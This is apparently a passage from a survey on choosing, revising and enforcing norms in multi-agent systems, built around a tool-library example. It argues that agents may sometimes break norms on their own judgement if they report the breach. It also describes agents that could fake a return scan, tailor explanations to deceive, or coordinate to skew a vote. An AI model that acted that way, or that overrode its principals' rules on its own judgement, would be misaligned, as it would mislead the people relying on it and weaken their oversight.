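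### What other members lose

Maya has planned her evening around the ladder. If every agent returned tools only when its own reasoning favoured doing so, she could rely very little on a booking. In *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, Sherwin attributes the benefits of rules to their makers' expertise and to the way clear, general rules coordinate behaviour. An agent that reconsiders every norm gives up some of that expertise and coordination.

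The problem remains even if an agent counts other people's reliance on a norm among the effects of breaking it. In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) argues that what a person has reason to do can always differ from what a community has reason to require, even when the person counts the value of preserving the rule. Suppose library borrowers would claim an emergency for 100 late returns a year, and only ten of the claims would be sound. Refusing a sound claim causes 5 units of harm, and accepting an unsound one causes 1. Refusing every claim would then cause 50 units of harm a year and accepting every claim would cause 90, so the library should keep a strict deadline. Yet the ten borrowers with real emergencies would each have good reason to break it.

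Alexander finds this problem intractable. In *Between Legality and Anarchy*, de Almeida Ribeiro (2018) replies that it is real but manageable. A community can manage part of it by keeping the norm in force while excusing some people who break it. It can also write exceptions for common emergencies in advance, so that someone like Maya knows when a tool might be late. Both remedies work only if the community can tell sound claims from unsound ones.

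### Self-interest and private rankings

An agent's owner has an incentive to describe convenience as a value. Singh and Singh mention Tesla's "assertive" driving mode, in which a car might roll through a junction where traffic law generally requires a complete stop. A manufacturer could defend this as promoting progress. In the library, Maya's agent could similarly defend her weekly rebooking as care for the drill.

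*When and How to Violate Norms* proposes that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above more important values of other people. If life matters more than pleasure, then another person's life matters more than the agent's own pleasure. This constraint would rule out most abuses if agents applied it honestly, but a self-interested agent would also be judging which values were lesser.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that other people can apply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone in the same situation broke the norm. The researchers analysed answers from 301 people about jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. The 25 situations included a customer who had dropped a spoon and needed a clean one, and another who wanted to buy a second soda. Participants judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable,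 and rated how it would affect the people involved and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it. That last rating tracked their judgements most closely. The study measured what people accept, which may differ from what is right, but acceptance matters in a community that has to live with the result.

If everybody whose neighbour's house was damaged in a storm kept a ladder overnight, the library would have a few late ladders each winter, but the booking system would collapse if everybody kept tools whenever it suited them. The other members should choose the description of an agent's situation, because the agent could cheat by describing it so narrowly that hardly anybody else would ever share it, for example as "renovating a third-floor flat with a drill due on a Thursday".

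Honest agents can also disagree with the community. Bench-Capon and Modgil want each agent to have a ranking of values that its society accepts, and they propose deriving one from court decisions and from stories with a moral. Several rankings may fit the same evidence, though, and they think some diversity could be useful. In their version of Aesop's fable, an ant agrees to pay a grasshopper for a summer of singing. When the harvest fails, the ant will starve if it pays and the grasshopper will starve if it doesn't. They consider either choice justifiable. That may be true of the ant, but a community is harder to predict when its agents can justifiably do opposite things in the same situation. It seems reasonable to expect an agent to use the community's ranking where one exists, and its own only for what that ranking leaves out.

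### Reporting and review

The library's log would record the same late return whether Omar kept the ladder to save a ceiling or forgot to return it. Chopra and Singh consider accountability necessary for judging outcomes that look ethical or unethical at first sight. In practice, an agent that breaks a norm should report the violation and explain why.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, studied such reasons in a simulated pandemic. Two hundred agents moved between places such as homes, offices and a hospital, chose whether to wear a mask, and explained their choice to agents they met. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. Some simulated societies used explanations tailored to the values of both parties, and others shared either everything or the rules behind the decision:

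| Explanation | Accepted | Average payoff (−3 to 3) | Private information kept back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| everything | 58% | 0.59 | none |
| decision rules | 58% | 0.62 | almost none |
| tailored to values | 60% | 0.70 | 25% |

This is only weak evidence for a duty to justify violations. Agents gave reasons in all three societies, so the experiment did not compare explaining with staying silent. They could also identify one another's values, which is unrealistic in an open system. Tailoring reasons to the listener also has a drawback, because a dishonest agent would do the same.

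Somebody therefore has to check an agent's reasons for breaking a norm, and *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for doing so. It distinguishes four kinds of intentional violation: ordinary disobedience, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. When an agent claims a justified exception, the institution records the violation and checks that the justification is relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the justification passes and the community's policy allows it, the institution waives or reduces the penalty, but the norm stays the same and the violation stays on record. If the claim fails, the institution normally treats the case as ordinary disobedience.

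Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that it assumes an infallible institution whose decisions cannot be contested. They also treat civil disobedience, but not justified exceptions, as a signal that a norm may need reform. That seems to ignore useful evidence, because ten waivers for leaking roofs would be a good reason to amend the return norm.

### Omar's ladder

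Omar's agent first looks for a way to comply. Omar cannot extend the loan because Maya is waiting, she does not answer a message asking her to swap days, and neither the librarian nor anybody with another ladder replies. His remaining options are:

| Option | Neighbour's home | Maya | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| return the ladder at six | hole stays open until somebody finds another ladder | gets the ladder on time | accurate |
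| keep it until nine on Monday and report this | hole covered on Monday morning | waits 15 hours | accurate |
| keep it all week in case of more rain | hole covered on Monday morning | waits a week | accurate |
| scan the tag at six but keep the ladder | hole covered on Monday morning | finds an empty locker | false |

Keeping the ladder until Monday morning is the least harmful way to break the norm. Keeping it for a whole week would harm Maya much more without closing the hole any sooner, and a false scan would mislead her and keep the violation out of the log.

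Before six, the agent tells Maya and the library why the ladder will be late and when it will be back. With the neighbour's permission, it attaches a photograph of the roof but not of the bedroom. The photograph and the weather records are objective evidence for the claim, and reporting before the deadline is some evidence that Omar believed it. The delay keeps Maya from painting for an evening, but the leak could bring down the neighbour's ceiling. If Maya had needed the ladder for a leak of her own, Omar could not have justified putting his neighbour's home before hers.

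The log still records a late return. At the next meeting, Maya can argue that Omar should have called a roofer, and the members can decide whether to excuse him. They might also add an exception that lets a borrower return a ladder up to 24 hours late to prevent urgent damage to a home, after notifying the next borrower. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that any match between a community's norms and its members' values is temporary, since members come and go and their values change. The members would need to review the exception too, especially if agents appeared to be reporting leaks that didn't exist.

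## Whose values: choosing and revising a community's norms

The ranking used to settle the tool library's conflicts in earlier examples put privacy first, fair access second and care for the tools last. Omar ranks the values this way, and Ruth ranks them in reverse. The methods for selecting norms by optimisation or simulation start from values and weights that somebody has already chosen, so they don't explain how a library with members like Ruth and Omar should choose them.

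### Averaging

To combine its members' values by calculation, a community needs to know how much each value matters to each member, and how well each member thinks each option serves each value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) treats these weights and judgements separately. In its example, four friends choose between a private car and a shared one. One friend rates the private car 6 out of 7 for power, because he can decide where to go, but only 3 for safety, because he thinks he drives badly.

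An earlier method by Lera-Leri and others looks for the single value system that is closest to everybody's. A setting called p determines how heavily large distances count. Suppose five members of the library give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

| Setting | Weight for the library | What it minimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 | 0.2 (the median) | the total distance from the members |
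| p = 2 | 0.34 (the average) | the total squared distance |
| p = ∞ | 0.5 (halfway between the extremes) | the distance from the least satisfied member |

With p = 1, the result would be the same if the member at 0.9 had said 0.3. With p = ∞, the three members in the middle have no influence. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, so the library would have to take a position on fairness before it could calculate a result.

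### People first or values first

The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose somebody proposes that borrowers hand tools directly to the next person instead of using the lockers. Ruth thinks this would be bad for the tools, because the librarian could no longer inspect them between loans, but good for privacy, because no scanner would record the handover. Omar thinks that it would be good for the tools, because the next borrower would notice any damage at once, but bad for privacy, because his neighbours would see what he had borrowed. Leaving fair access aside, their numbers might be:

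| | Ruth | Omar | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of care | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight of privacy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the norm on care | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the norm on privacy | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The library can work out each member's overall score and then average the scores, or it can average the weights and judgements and then work out one score:

```
values first:   Ruth   0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.9    = −0.22
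                Omar   0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (−0.5)    = −0.22
                average of the two                 = −0.22   reject

people first:   0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2              =  0.20   adopt
```

Both members oppose the norm, yet the library adopts it if it combines people first. Each member expects the norm to harm the value they care about most, and averaging the weights separately from the judgements loses the link between a member's weights and their own judgements. The two orders always give the same result if all members have the same weights or all make the same judgements.

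Combining values first seems safer for deciding on a particular norm, because it can never lead the library to adopt a norm that every member opposes. Combining people first gives the library a shared value system that it can apply to norms nobody has judged yet. The library could use that system to draft proposals and then check each one against the members' own scores.

### Several agreements instead of one

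The average of Ruth's and Omar's weights makes care and privacy equally important, which neither of them believes. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore look for several agreements, each for a group of people who already think alike. Every agent states its weights, its judgements and how far it will move on each. The procedure then repeats three steps:

1. Two agents become neighbours if the distance between them is within the stricter agent's limits, for both weights and judgements.
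2. Each agent moves a little towards its neighbours and a little back towards its original position.
3. Neighbours that have drifted too far apart separate, and agents that have come close enough become neighbours.

The pull towards the original position weakens over time, so neighbours end up with the same value system. An agent that finds no neighbours keeps its own.

Agents resist change most on the values they care about. In a group's final judgement, each member's opinion counts in proportion to 1/(1 − w)², where w is the weight the member gives the value. Suppose Omar gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and judges the named waiting list at −0.8 for privacy. Another member gives privacy a weight of 0.2 and judges the list at −0.2. Omar's opinion counts four times as much, so the two settle on −0.68 rather than the plain average of −0.5.

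One test used data from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that consulted its residents about energy policy in 2020. The data covered 876 people, six policies and five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, and the loosest produced a single agreement. Of the eight groups, one ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands best, and another ranked it worst.

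Most people were closer to their group's value system than to a single consensus. This is partly because smaller groups can fit their members more closely, and the fit would be perfect if each of the 876 people had their own group. The comparison also scores both methods with a formula that only the new method is designed to maximise.

A second test used the European Values Study questions on religion, adoption and divorce, described earlier, for 36 countries. With medium limits, the countries formed two groups. One was mainly Eastern European, but included Italy and Portugal, and gave more weight to religion. The other was mainly Western European. According to the published text, the more religious group judged both adoption and divorce more favourably. The figures for Albania and Sweden show the opposite, so the labels are probably swapped.

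Several agreements are useful when a decision can differ between groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could propose different policies in different areas. The library could let a group of owners set stricter rules for their own tools. But the library has only one drill, so Maya and Omar must follow the same rule about who gets it next.

### Learning value systems from choices

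Few members would fill in a table of weights and judgements for every proposal, so a program might try to infer them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a program first learns the grounding of each value from people's comparisons, then learns each agent's weights from its behaviour.

For the grounding, experts compare two courses of events with respect to one value. The comparison is a number between 0 and 1:

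```
y = e^a / (e^a + e^b)
```

Here a and b are ratings of how well each course of events aligns with the value. If an expert rates them 3 and 2, y is 0.73, and if the ratings are equal, y is 0.5. A neural network learns to score individual actions so that the total scores reproduce these comparisons.

The program estimates the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. It tries a set of weights, predicts how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts them until the prediction matches the observed behaviour. A single choice only narrows the weights to a range. Suppose a driver can take a city route that scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a motorway that scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who takes the motorway gives up 0.3 of efficiency for 0.8 of sustainability, so efficiency matters to that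 driver at most about 2.7 times as much as sustainability.

The method did well in a simulated tower-block fire with two values, professionalism and "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions). After 10,000 comparisons for each value, it recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002. The value systems it learned correctly ranked more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences.

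In a simulation based on part of Shanghai's road network, the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the agents' routes but was sometimes wrong about how much weight they gave each value. For one agent the true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the program learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The learned weights still predicted 95% of this agent's preferences between pairs of routes.

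Such an error matters more when a community is choosing norms, because a new norm can create a conflict between values that the same behavior used to serve. Ruth always returns tools early, which helps both fair access and care. Suppose the library considers holding each tool for a day after every loan so the librarian can inspect it. This would be good for care and bad for access, and the library would have to ask Ruth which matters more to her, because her early returns don't show it.

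Conditions in the tests were also easier than they would be in a real community. The simulated agents acted on their values, and the program was given their complete decision rules instead of a limited sample of their choices. The method also assumes that all members share one grounding, in which case they would all make the same judgements and the order of aggregation would not matter. But Ruth and Omar disagree about how handing tools over affects privacy. In an open system, the log also records what Maya's agent did, which may reflect its maker's priorities more than hers.

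### Negotiating norms with Nova

When everybody has to follow the same norm, the members' agents can negotiate over it. Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, built an agent that negotiates by editing the norms in the other side's latest offer. The norms are commitments, prohibitions and authorisations between two parties, in the form that Singh proposed. The agent can make three kinds of edit:

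- change one of the parties, for example from a whole government agency to a single officer;
- change the condition or the content, for example by requiring a patient's consent;
- change the type, for example from an authorisation to a prohibition.

The negotiators share a vocabulary, but each has private information about what promotes or demotes its values. An edit's score is the total weight of the values it promotes minus the total weight of those it demotes. If a hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, narrowing access from the agency to one officer scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The size of the effect doesn't change the score, so a slight loss of privacy lowers the score as much as a disastrous one.

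The agent builds a graph of offers by starting from the other side's opening offer and repeatedly applying edits with a positive score, so each step gives an offer that is better for the agent. It first makes offers near the far end of the graph, then moves back toward that opening offer as the deadline approaches. When several offers are equally good for it, it chooses the one most similar to the other side's last offer. It accepts any offer that scores at least as well as the one it was about to make.

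In one example, the government agency asks for access to all patient records and the hospital responds with a ban. The agency then limits its request to national security cases, and the hospital proposes restricting that access to a single officer. Editing can produce norms like this one, which neither side started with, and that is its main advantage over choosing between two fixed proposals.

In the experiment, 16 computer science students played the government agency while a program played the hospital. Seven had the challenging task of getting access without any conditions. The other nine could settle for access for one officer in national security cases. The students negotiated with both Nova and a simpler baseline program, without knowing which was which. The baseline also began with its best offer, but it conceded one step per round regardless of the time left and chose at random between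 offers at the same step.

| | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: baseline | Effect size | Concession: Nova | Concession: baseline | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of the two sides (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 0.61 | 8.56 | 9.78 | 0.23 |
| Rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 0.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 | 1.09 |
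| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 0.83 | 4.78 | 3.33 | 0.82 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 0.07 | 4.78 | 4.00 | 0.48 |

The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Several effects are large, but with so few people, most could be due to chance. The differences in score and in rounds were not statistically significant in either setting. The differences in the participants' three ratings were significant only in the concession setting. In the challenging setting, one student gave Nova a 1 and the baseline a 10 after reaching similar agreements with both.

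Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster, but their figures better support the narrower claim that it fails less often, which would still be useful. Three students in each setting reached no agreement with the baseline. If those failures counted as zero, the baseline's successful negotiations averaged about 0.5 in both settings, the same as Nova's overall average.

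The experiment covered one norm, two parties and values that the students received as instructions. Aydoğan and colleagues list more parties, more norms and negotiations between people as future work. Adding parties would seriously complicate negotiation, because the protocol Nova uses requires every party to accept the final offer. In a library with forty members, each would have a veto. Maya benefits from the current return norm, so her agent could refuse every offer until time ran out.

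### Value-norm equilibrium

A norm that suits every member of a community may not suit the membership a few months later. Ajmeri and colleagues use the term "value-norm equilibrium" for a state in which a community's norms and its members' values align, so that members can comply with the norms while acting on their values. The idea came out of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar that De Vos and colleagues reported on. Ajmeri and colleagues' paper is a research agenda that sets out six challenges for other researchers and contains no algorithm or experiment. They think that a community can function well enough near equilibrium, and that some disobedience may even be desirable.

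They distinguish six kinds of misalignment, mostly with examples from a pandemic:

| Mismatch between | Their example | In the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a person's action and own values | someone gets vaccinated despite religious objections | Omar, who puts privacy first, looks up what a neighbour has borrowed |
| a person's action and a norm | someone doesn't wear a mask | Omar returns the ladder late |
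| a person's values and a norm | mandatory vaccination | Omar has to appear on a named waiting list |
| a person's values and society's values | a lung patient works with people who don't wear masks | Ruth lends her drill to members who don't care about tools |
| a norm and society's values | a vaccination rule outlasts the pandemic | the seven-day limit still applies after the library buys five more drills |
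| a norm and society's behaviour | most passengers ignore a strict mask rule | nobody wipes the ladder |

Maya's weekly rebooking doesn't quite fit any of these. Her action complies with the norm and may suit her own values, but it works against a value the community holds. The closest match is the mismatch between a norm and society's values, which would locate the problem in the return norm rather than in Maya's behaviour. That diagnosis may be more useful, since the library can change its norm but not her software.

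Two processes can reduce misalignment. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms. In value reflection, a member reconsiders how much each value matters, or becomes aware of a preference that had not come up before. An agent might prompt value reflection by consulting its principal after repeatedly finding no action that satisfies both the norms and the principal's values. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a community needs both processes. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation may keep changing its norms to meet every passing demand, and the norms may become increasingly rigid or complicated.

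Value reflection carries a risk that norm revision does not, because an organisation that succeeded in "influencing the values" of its members, as the agenda puts it, could bring almost any norm into equilibrium. Ajmeri and colleagues say, however, that reflection should not undermine autonomy or pluralism. In the library, this would mean that Omar's agent may ask him whether he still objects to the named list, but the library may not keep prompting him until he stops objecting.

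### Tipping points and timing

Misalignment may build up gradually and then have a sudden effect. Ajmeri and colleagues propose two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces a change in the norms, for example when members stop trusting the organisation to protect something important and no longer follow its rules. At the second, a norm has become so well established that it changes what people value. Nobody has yet worked out where these thresholds lie.

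A simple example shows why they are hard to predict. Suppose ten borrowers are expected to clean the sander, and one gives up. Another will give up once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten then stop cleaning. If the person who was waiting for one defector had waited for two, only the first borrower would have stopped. A survey of average commitment to clean tools would hardly distinguish the two groups.

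For this reason, Ajmeri and colleagues want communities to monitor more than compliance. One late return may mean little, but a pattern of late returns, or of complaints about the same norm, is a sign that something is wrong with the norm. They also suggest that agents could test a norm by deliberately breaking it in a low-risk way that promotes a value, and explaining why. These tests could produce useful evidence, but an agent like Maya's could describe almost any violation as a test.

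Timing also matters because circumstances, norms and values change at different speeds. If the library's members notice a shortage of drills in April but meet only in June, they will shorten the loan period after most of the decks are finished. If they changed the period every week, nobody could plan a job. The agenda calls for methods from control theory to find a sustainable rate of change.

### What norm revision can already do

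Programs that revise norms already exist. Ajmeri and colleagues cite a method that Dell'Anna and colleagues published in 2022 for revising conditional norms using data on a system's execution. They also cite a 2023 method by Morris-Martin and colleagues that creates norms while a system is running, at the direction of its agents.

These two sources of information would complement each other in the library. A program that searched the log could find that most unmet requests for the drill came in weeks when the previous borrower had rebooked it, and propose an exception to the right to rebook. It would miss the librarian who reads loan histories out of curiosity, because this doesn't change any bookings, but a member who found out could request a new norm against it. Members' requests for new norms would not be enough on their own, because Omar has stopped asking for the drill and may not bother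 to complain.

According to Ajmeri and colleagues, existing revision methods mostly respond to how effective norms are or how well agents comply with them, not to values. A program that aimed only to raise compliance could do so by making the norm easier to obey. For example, if it extended the loan period from seven days to sixty, late returns would almost disappear, but one borrower could keep the drill from everyone else for two months.

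They would prefer a four-stage process: diagnosis of the misalignment, a search for possible changes, deliberation among the members, and implementation. Nova's edits already provide one way to generate possible changes, and aggregation can help members compare them. Diagnosis is the weakest part because it depends on measures of misalignment that nobody has developed yet.

### Minorities

Choosing norms by adding up everyone's scores can leave the same few people worse off each time. Suppose the library considers making all tools due by ten on Monday morning. 37 members would gain 0.1 each, and the three who work on Mondays would lose 0.9 each. The total is 3.7 − 2.7 = 1, so the library adopts the norm. If the next three norms also suit people with free weekdays, the same three members lose four times, even though each decision looked reasonable on its own.

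The library could catch this by adding up the whole rulebook's effects on each member and rejecting any change that takes somebody below an agreed minimum. Ajmeri and colleagues also want measures of misalignment to take minority values into account, but they don't define any such measures. Separate agreements offer less protection than they seem to, because a member who forms a group of one has a value system that fits perfectly but gains no influence over the Monday deadline.

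### Newcomers and leavers

Somebody who joins in June has to follow norms that other people adopted in March. The library could treat joining as consent, which is reasonable if there is another tool library nearby and less so if there isn't. A newcomer also has no record of past choices, so a program that learns value systems from the log would represent only the established members' values.

People who leave can distort the picture even more. Suppose eight of the forty members think the return norm is unfair, so 80% are satisfied with it. If those eight give up and leave, satisfaction rises to 100% even though the norm hasn't changed. A community that measured equilibrium only among its current members would count this as an improvement. The library could ask people why they are leaving and give each norm an expiry date, so that newcomers would get a vote on every norm within a year or two.

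### Manipulating the procedure

Members can also gain influence by misreporting their values. In the earlier example with five weights for privacy, the average was 0.34. If the member at 0.3 claimed 0.9, the average would rise to 0.46. The median would stay at 0.2, which is a good reason to prefer the median when combining weights for a single value. It is less convenient for a whole value system, because the medians for several values don't necessarily add up to 1.

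The same trick works on the method for finding several agreements. Omar's judgement about the named waiting list counted four times as much as the other member's because he gave privacy a weight of 0.6. If he claimed 0.8 and stayed in the group, his judgement would count sixteen times as much. Agents can also manipulate a program that learns from their behaviour if they act for a few weeks as though they cared about whatever value would help them later.

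An open system makes this worse, because one company can supply many of the agents. If fifteen of the library's forty members used the same booking app, its maker could have all fifteen agents report similar weights, make the same demands in a negotiation and request the same revisions. Ajmeri and colleagues want deliberation to be fair, hard to manipulate and transparent to the people it affects, but they leave the design to others. For a community as small as the library, the simplest protection is to let agents draft proposals and explain their likely effects, and to have the members themselves vote, with one vote each.

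## Enforcing norms and the values behind them

A vote at the members' meeting doesn't change Maya's software. If the tool library bans rebooking while somebody is waiting, its booking program can either refuse such a booking, which is called regimentation, or accept it, record a violation and impose a sanction. Bench-Capon and Modgil also mention building norms into the agents themselves, but an open community can't do this because it has no access to its members' code.

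### Blocking an action or punishing it

| | Regimentation | Monitoring and sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the community must observe | the attempt, before it takes effect | the violation, and who committed it |
| What it must control | the means of acting | something the member wants to keep |
| Main costs | building the block, and losing justified violations | records, inspections, disputes and mistaken penalties |
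| Norms it suits | bans on actions inside the software | duties to act, and bans on conduct elsewhere |
| Values it protects best | those that one violation can damage for good | those where the community can make up for the harm |

The library can regiment bookings, which all pass through its program, but not the return norm, because no program can make Maya carry a drill back to the lockers. The library also can't stop her from lending the drill to a friend at home.

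Once a block is in place, it takes almost no effort to apply. A volunteer might need an afternoon to program the ban on rebooking, while inspecting forty returned tools at five minutes each takes more than three hours every month. But a block also stops violations that would serve a value, as when the park's bollards stop an ambulance.

Privacy is a good candidate for regimentation. If a neighbour reads Omar's loan history, no fine can make the neighbour forget it, so the library should restrict access to the records. Sanctions suit fair access better, because if a tool arrives late, the library can let the next borrower keep it longer. Care for the tools is harder to protect, since most damage happens in members' homes. A camera in every locker would reveal some of the damage, but it would also reduce privacy by recording who borrowed what.

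### A sanction as a second norm

In NPL, a missed deadline ends Maya's obligation, so the library needs another norm to make her bring the drill back. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, show how to connect a norm to the one that follows its violation, using the example of litter in a public square. The first norm forbids people to drop litter. The second applies when somebody violates the first, and obliges that person to pick the litter up before leaving. Only somebody who also violates the second norm has to pay a fine.

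The library could use the same structure:

```
norm return_tool
   who:          any member M who borrows a tool T
   must:         return(T) within 7 days

norm bring_it_back
   starts when:  M violates return_tool
   must:         return(T) within 2 days

norm late_fee
   starts when:  M violates bring_it_back
   must:         pay 10 euros within 14 days
```

If Maya returns the drill on the eighth day, the log records a violation but she pays nothing. If she still has it after the ninth day, she owes ten euros. In Mellema and Dignum's logic, a duty to repair a violation lasts until the agent repairs it, so paying the fee would not let her keep the drill.

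Their logic also gives each violation a time. In some earlier logics, an agent was either in violation of a norm or not, so a second offence made no difference. With times attached, each piece of litter an agent drops creates a separate duty to pick it up. The logic still handles overlapping deadlines poorly. Under it, a tenant doesn't owe June's rent until May's deadline has passed or the tenant has paid for May.

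A norm of the same form can apply to witnesses. In the square, anyone who sees somebody drop litter must object, and if the witness stays silent, a third person must object. Such "meta-norms" would help the library catch violations that its log can't detect, though some members may not want to report their neighbours.

Maya might also refuse to pay the fee. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues note in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, that a chain of penalties ends when the community can force a penalty on the violator. Here, the booking program could refuse Maya's requests until she pays, so the sanctions ultimately depend on regimentation. This would not work on a member about to leave, but a deposit would, because the library would already have the money.

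### When a fine deters

Suppose an agent gains g by violating a norm, the community detects violations with probability p, and the fine is F. An agent that considers only costs and benefits will comply if the expected fine is larger than the gain:

```
p × F > g,   so   F > g / p
```

This is the reasoning behind the economic model of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. Suppose that returning the sander dirty saves a member three euros' worth of time, and that an inspection always reveals the dirt:

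| Returns inspected | Fine must be more than |
| --- | --- |
| all of them | €3 |
| one in two | €6 |
| one in ten | €30 |

The library could save a lot of work by inspecting fewer tools and charging more. However, mistakes also become more expensive. If honest members pay the fine with probability q, they expect to lose q × F even when they comply, so the condition becomes:

```
(p − q) × F > g
```

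Suppose the librarian inspects one return in ten and wrongly calls a clean sander dirty one time in five. Then p is 0.1, q is 0.02, and the fine must exceed €37.50. Careful members would pay an average of about 75 cents per loan in mistaken fines.

The same arithmetic helps explain a simulation in Andrighetto and Villatoro's *The Normative Power of Sanction*. A hundred agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and agents who cooperated may penalise a partner who defected. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If a penalty of 3 were certain, defecting would earn only 2. But agents start with a 50% chance of imposing the penalty, so a defector can expect 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, still more than cooperating earns. With a penalty of 5, the expected payoff falls to 2.5. In the simulation, a bare penalty of 3 was too low to bring about cooperation, and a penalty of 5 had a much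 stronger effect.

A penalty of 3 could be enough if it came with a message that the defector had broken a norm and at least 70 of the agents held the norm at the start. With a penalty of 5, adding the message reduced the number of penalties from 37,757 to 31,221, and their total cost by about 17%. The published figure of 20.93% is the reduction divided by the smaller total. When Andrighetto and Villatoro switched off all enforcement after step 600, cooperation lasted longer among agents that had received messages.

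This result comes partly from the design, because a penalty with a message counts three times as much as a bare penalty when an agent judges how important the norm is. The simulation therefore shows what happens if agents respond to such messages, and an agent that pursues only its owner's convenience might not respond. Still, the library could easily write "Omar has waited five weeks" on a late notice.

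### Agents that weigh norms when they plan

Winikoff and colleagues describe how to build a BDI agent that makes this kind of comparison itself. BDI agents have beliefs, desires and intentions, and choose among plans that a programmer has written. The programmer turns each norm into a choice among three plans: comply, knowingly violate the norm, or carry on because the norm doesn't apply. Each plan has a list of consequences, and the agent chooses a plan whose consequences it ranks at least as high as those of the alternatives.

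In their example, an agent has to get to work. A shared ride costs 3, driving costs 2 and a train ticket costs 1. Travelling without a ticket has an expected cost of 1.5, which already allows for the chance of escaping the fine. The agent multiplies the price of the ticket by a factor that reflects how it feels about paying for public services:

| Factor | Ticket counts as | Expected fine | On the train, the agent |
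| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | buys a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | travels without one |

The fine is the same in both rows, but whether it is high enough depends on the agent's values and changes at a factor of 1.5.

A third result concerns an agent that values sustainability and would take the train if there were no ticket norm. When driving costs less than both the ticket and the expected fine, the norm leads the agent to drive instead. This puts another car on the road without violating the norm, so a train operator that looked only at ticket violations would not notice. Similarly, a high late fee might lead some of the library's members to stop borrowing tools.

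The method works with existing agent platforms without modifying them. Bans on a state, such as being on a train without a ticket, are difficult because these platforms don't look ahead to the results of a plan. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket. The consequences of fare-dodging include a loss of reputation, but the preference rules compare only speed and cost, so reputation doesn't affect the agent's choice. Winikoff and colleagues have built one worked example and have not yet measured how much the extra reasoning slows a larger system.

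### The smoking simulations

Dechesne and Dignum (2011), in *No Smoking Here*, studied how a population's attitudes to rules affect a new law. Their simulated customers visit a café before and after a smoking ban. Half of them, chosen at random, favour smoking. Each customer also follows one type of norm:

- lawful agents obey the law;
- social agents do what most of the people present prefer;
- private agents follow their own judgement.

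Dechesne and Dignum tried twelve mixes of the three types. When more than half of the agents were lawful, the café did well after the ban, because non-smokers could rely on clean air. When most agents were social, the number of customers usually fell. Non-smokers left because of the smoke, and lawful agents left because nobody was upholding the law.

The three types correspond to the values of compliance, conformity and consistency. Ranking all three gives six kinds of personality, from "authoritarian" (law first, then other people, then oneself) to "anarchist" (the reverse). A society's mix of personalities represents its culture. The three values are about following rules, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when people care about health. Because lawful agents obey automatically, it also can't show how large a fine would have to be. *No smoking here* (Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues,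 2013), a longer article with two simulations, discusses the difficulty of modelling sanctions and relating them to values and culture.

A related model gives agents values that bear on smoking itself. It comes from a research project described in SEMIRA's *Simulating the Emergent Impact of Regulations Across cultures*. The agents have four needs: nicotine, avoiding smoke, company and comfort. When these conflict, the agents choose according to how they rank health, hedonism, individualism and equality. A smoker in the pub can smoke inside and risk a reproach, or go outside and be less comfortable. The researchers compared two cultures with different rankings and found that differences in what motivates agents could significantly change the whole group's behaviour. But these agents don't reason about the law, so the model can't separate respect for a ban from dislike of smoke.

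SEMIRA also collected survey data. In 2009, 87% of Dutch respondents reported seeing people smoke inside a bar, compared with 39% in Portugal and 13% in Italy. Before the bans took effect, support for them had been highest in Italy and lowest in the Netherlands. This fits the idea that a society's values affect compliance, but three countries is a small sample, and some Dutch smoking was legal because cafés could set up separate smoking areas. Strong support rose in all three countries after the bans began, so the laws may have changed people's attitudes as well.

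### What a compliance rate doesn't show

The University of Exeter describes research on smoking bans in countries including Norway, Sweden and the UK, where formal enforcement was limited. Smokers began to expect disapproval and went outside to smoke, even at private homes that the law didn't cover. A smoker who goes outside only to avoid disapproval complies with the norm without caring about other people's health.

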